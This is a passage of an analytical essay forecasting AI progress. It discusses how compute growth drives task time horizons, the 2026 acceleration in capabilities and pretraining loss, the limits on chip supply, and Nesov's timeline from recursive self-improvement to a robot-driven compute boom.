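- **From experiments to algorithms.** Over time, algorithmic efficiency grows in proportion to the growth of experiment compute. An estimate for OpenAI puts the ratio at about 0.95.
- **Adding the two effects.** If training compute and experiment compute grow at the same rate, the time horizon's growth is proportional to that rate.

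With growth measured on a logarithmic scale, the result is:

time horizon growth = 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) × compute growth ≈ 0.89 × compute growth

If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon. In the middle case for the early 2030s, compute growth falls to 42% of its old rate, so a time horizon that used to double every seven months would double about every 17 months.

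Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecast, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would then complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the old trend suggests. It would complete them 80% of the time seven years later than on the old trend. The hardest milestones are delayed the most because more of the progress needed to reach them happens after growth slows.

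The first step was checked on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but use the same algorithms. A single power law fitted fairly well over about a 10,000-fold range of compute, but the gains seemed to shrink for the largest models. If they do shrink, a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI's ability to do week-long tasks by seven years instead of two.

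The second step treats compute as the only input to research. Including human researchers as another input changes the result little, since halving compute growth would then cut time horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. A larger problem is that the model rules out AI systems speeding up research by supplying vastly more labour. That assumption becomes harder to defend as AI systems do more of the research.

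Compute and time horizons both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, so anything else that grew steadily, including the calendar year, would predict time horizons about as well as compute does. A forum writer made the same point using computer chips. Until about 2010, the calendar year predicted chip progress slightly better than cumulative investment did, but that may only be because investment grew steadily. It gives no reason to expect progress to continue unchanged if investment slows.

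### Capability sped up in 2026

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The leading model's time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By the time of the report, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the old rate. Under Whitfill and colleagues' model, compute for research and training would also have had to accelerate to roughly tenfold a year. But OpenAI's total compute only about quadrupled in 2025, much as it had in 2024, so something besides growth in total compute must have caused most of the acceleration.

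OpenAI's base models also improved unusually fast. Base models have been through only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed OpenAI's published loss figures for 13 models, measured on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Under the usual scaling laws, steady growth in compute should bring smaller and smaller reductions in loss.

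gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled for two years to make its pretraining runs larger. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it applied two years of research at once and could use chips that had piled up in the meantime. If that is right, the rapid fall in loss is partly a matter of catching up and will not continue at the same rate.

Broader measures of capability don't show the same break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary, reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If so, a model could gain a lot from long reasoning without predicting ordinary text much better, or predict text much better without gaining much from long reasoning.

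Kaplan of Anthropic similarly points out that loss is measured before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't reflect anything the model gains at that stage. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists examples of loss alongside a capability index Anthropic calls AECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
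| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text much better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the capability index. GPT-4o and o1 predict text almost equally well, but o1 scores about 15 points higher. Some of the largest gains in capability therefore did not come mainly from better pretraining, which has historically used most of the training compute.

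Kaplan says algorithmic progress has contributed most to the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Some record-setting Claude models of 2026 are strong evidence for this, since they were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, under a fifth of Grok 4's training compute.

### Whether the faster pace can last

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) argues that each leading company got a one-time gain from this change. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, OpenAI's rate of progress about doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. On this view, Anthropic's acceleration came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which it adopted later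 than OpenAI, and coding agents need not have caused it.

Each company continued at the faster pace afterwards, so this was more than a single jump. But developers may have sustained that pace partly by shifting compute into reinforcement learning, which started with a small share. That share cannot pass 100%, just as AI's share of wafers cannot, so once it is large, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total compute.

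AI could also sustain the pace by doing more of the research. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum essay, estimates that AI made engineers at AI companies about 1.6 times as productive but sped up overall AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.2. The overall speed-up is smaller because engineering is only part of the research and researchers also need compute for experiments. It is probably larger now, since models have improved since the estimate. The essay attributes perhaps 60 to 80% of AI progress to algorithms, a somewhat larger share than in the examples above.

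Low training compute is weaker evidence than it appears that algorithmic progress no longer needs compute, because the figure of 10²⁶ FLOP covers the training of a released model but not the experiments that produced its methods. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic may have trained its models so efficiently because it used far more compute to try out ideas.

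Small runs also leave room to grow with existing chips. Anthropic had an estimated 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Half of them, running for 90 days at 40% utilisation, could perform almost 2 × 10²⁷ operations:

595,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is nearly 20 times the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP model, enough for about two years of fourfold annual growth without any new chips. In the discussion started by backslashN, Nesov guesses that the largest Claude model may have used about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that Anthropic's next run will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷. He had expected 6 × 10²⁷, but that assumed lower-precision arithmetic. He also estimates that new training methods in 2026 raised effective compute about threefold.

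Anthropic probably has good reasons not to train at the maximum size, since larger models cost more to serve and larger runs leave fewer chips for experiments.

### Whether AI could speed up chipmaking

Very capable AI might remove the supply limit by helping companies make more chips. An engineer who builds AI tools for a Samsung fab estimates that AI able to do all computer-based office work at ten times human speed would raise growth in worldwide chip capacity from 7% a year to between 8.4 and 9.1%. For chips at 7 nm and below, growth would rise from 14% to between 16.8 and 18.2%. Humanoid robots would not change his estimates much.

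His main argument is that much of the work involves waiting:

- A wafer takes months to pass through the fab, and engineers usually need one to two years of trial production to raise the yield of a new process.
- An EUV machine takes four to five months to assemble, or seven to nine including installation in the fab.
- New equipment has to run for weeks or months before some faults appear, and concrete takes about a month to reach full strength.

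AI could analyse defects faster and choose better experiments, so a fab might need fewer trials. But simulation can't yet replace physical trials, because a small change at one step may cause a defect hundreds of steps later. Robots would add little inside the fab because machines already move and process the wafers, and people mainly do maintenance and repair.

The engineer's post twice gives ASML's output of EUV machines as 65 a quarter, but elsewhere as 65 a year. The yearly figure is correct, since ASML expects to ship about 65 in 2026. The error matters because the engineer writes that growth from 65 to more than 200 machines a year within two years would disprove the post's argument, and 65 a quarter would already be 260 a year.

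ASML, using ordinary planning and no such AI, is considering building about 110 machines in 2028, roughly 70% more than in 2026. This is far short of 200, but it shows that strong demand can noticeably speed up growth even without new technology.

The engineer's estimate is a guess that covers only the next two or three years. If the higher growth rates lasted ten years, capacity at 7 nm and below would grow 4.7- to 5.3-fold instead of 3.7-fold. But ten years would also leave time to build new mirror factories, develop different lithography methods and improve simulations. The estimate also leaves out better chip designs, which could raise the computing power of each wafer much sooner because chip design is mostly done on computers. AI's effect on chip supply is therefore likely to be small before 2030 and much harder to predict for the late 2030s.

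### Nesov's second compute boom

*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* assumes that AI will eventually remove the factory limit by building robots. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors. Takeoff is the point when this leads rapidly to superintelligence.

Nesov expects AI systems that can learn any job, but slowly, between 2028 and 2032. Today's models think much faster than people, but to gain a deep new skill, they need developers to create practice tasks and train a new version, which takes weeks to months. AI could automate all of this work, but the training would still take time. A thousand times as much compute would shorten a two-month training cycle to about an hour and a half.

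| Stage | Nesov's dates |
|---|---|
| AI automates the building of its successors | 2028–2032 |
| AI makes robots useful for most work | 2030–2034 |
| Robot industry can build as much compute as human industry | 2034–2039 |
| Compute production has grown another 1,000-fold | 2044–2050 |

These dates are an upper bound that assumes nobody finds a fundamentally better way for AI to learn. Such a discovery could come at any time, and Nesov thinks there is already enough compute to use it. He gives a 50% chance of takeoff by 2032, before growth in total compute has fully slowed. Without a ban, a pause or another disruption, he doesn't expect takeoff to come later than 2060.

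One commenter finds such a long wait surprising, because recent models have improved so quickly that superintelligence seems likely by 2030. Another objects that going without fundamental advances until 2040 or 2050 would be the longest such gap in modern technology. Nesov answers that the Transformer arguably took more than 60 years to invent. But a commenter points out that nobody could have used a Transformer until computers were fast enough. This weakens Nesov's example but supports the idea that algorithmic progress depends on compute.

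Another commenter, who expects robots sooner, notes that robotics is already a $50 billion industry and that optimistic forecasts put it at $2.5 trillion by 2035. Nesov replies that his dates are similar. He expects the robot industry to match the car industry's yearly revenue of $2 to $3 trillion between 2034 and 2039. He doubts that present sales show much demand for general-purpose robots, because about 85% of humanoid robots are sold in China, where three-quarters of the demand comes from education and research.

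The least certain assumption is that robot-run industry will double every year. Doubling that fast would require expanding every supplier in the chain, including those that make EUV mirrors and light sources, and the waiting times in a fab would still apply. If robot-run industry doubled every two years, a 1,000-fold increase would take 20 years, and the second compute boom would reach that level between 2054 and 2059.
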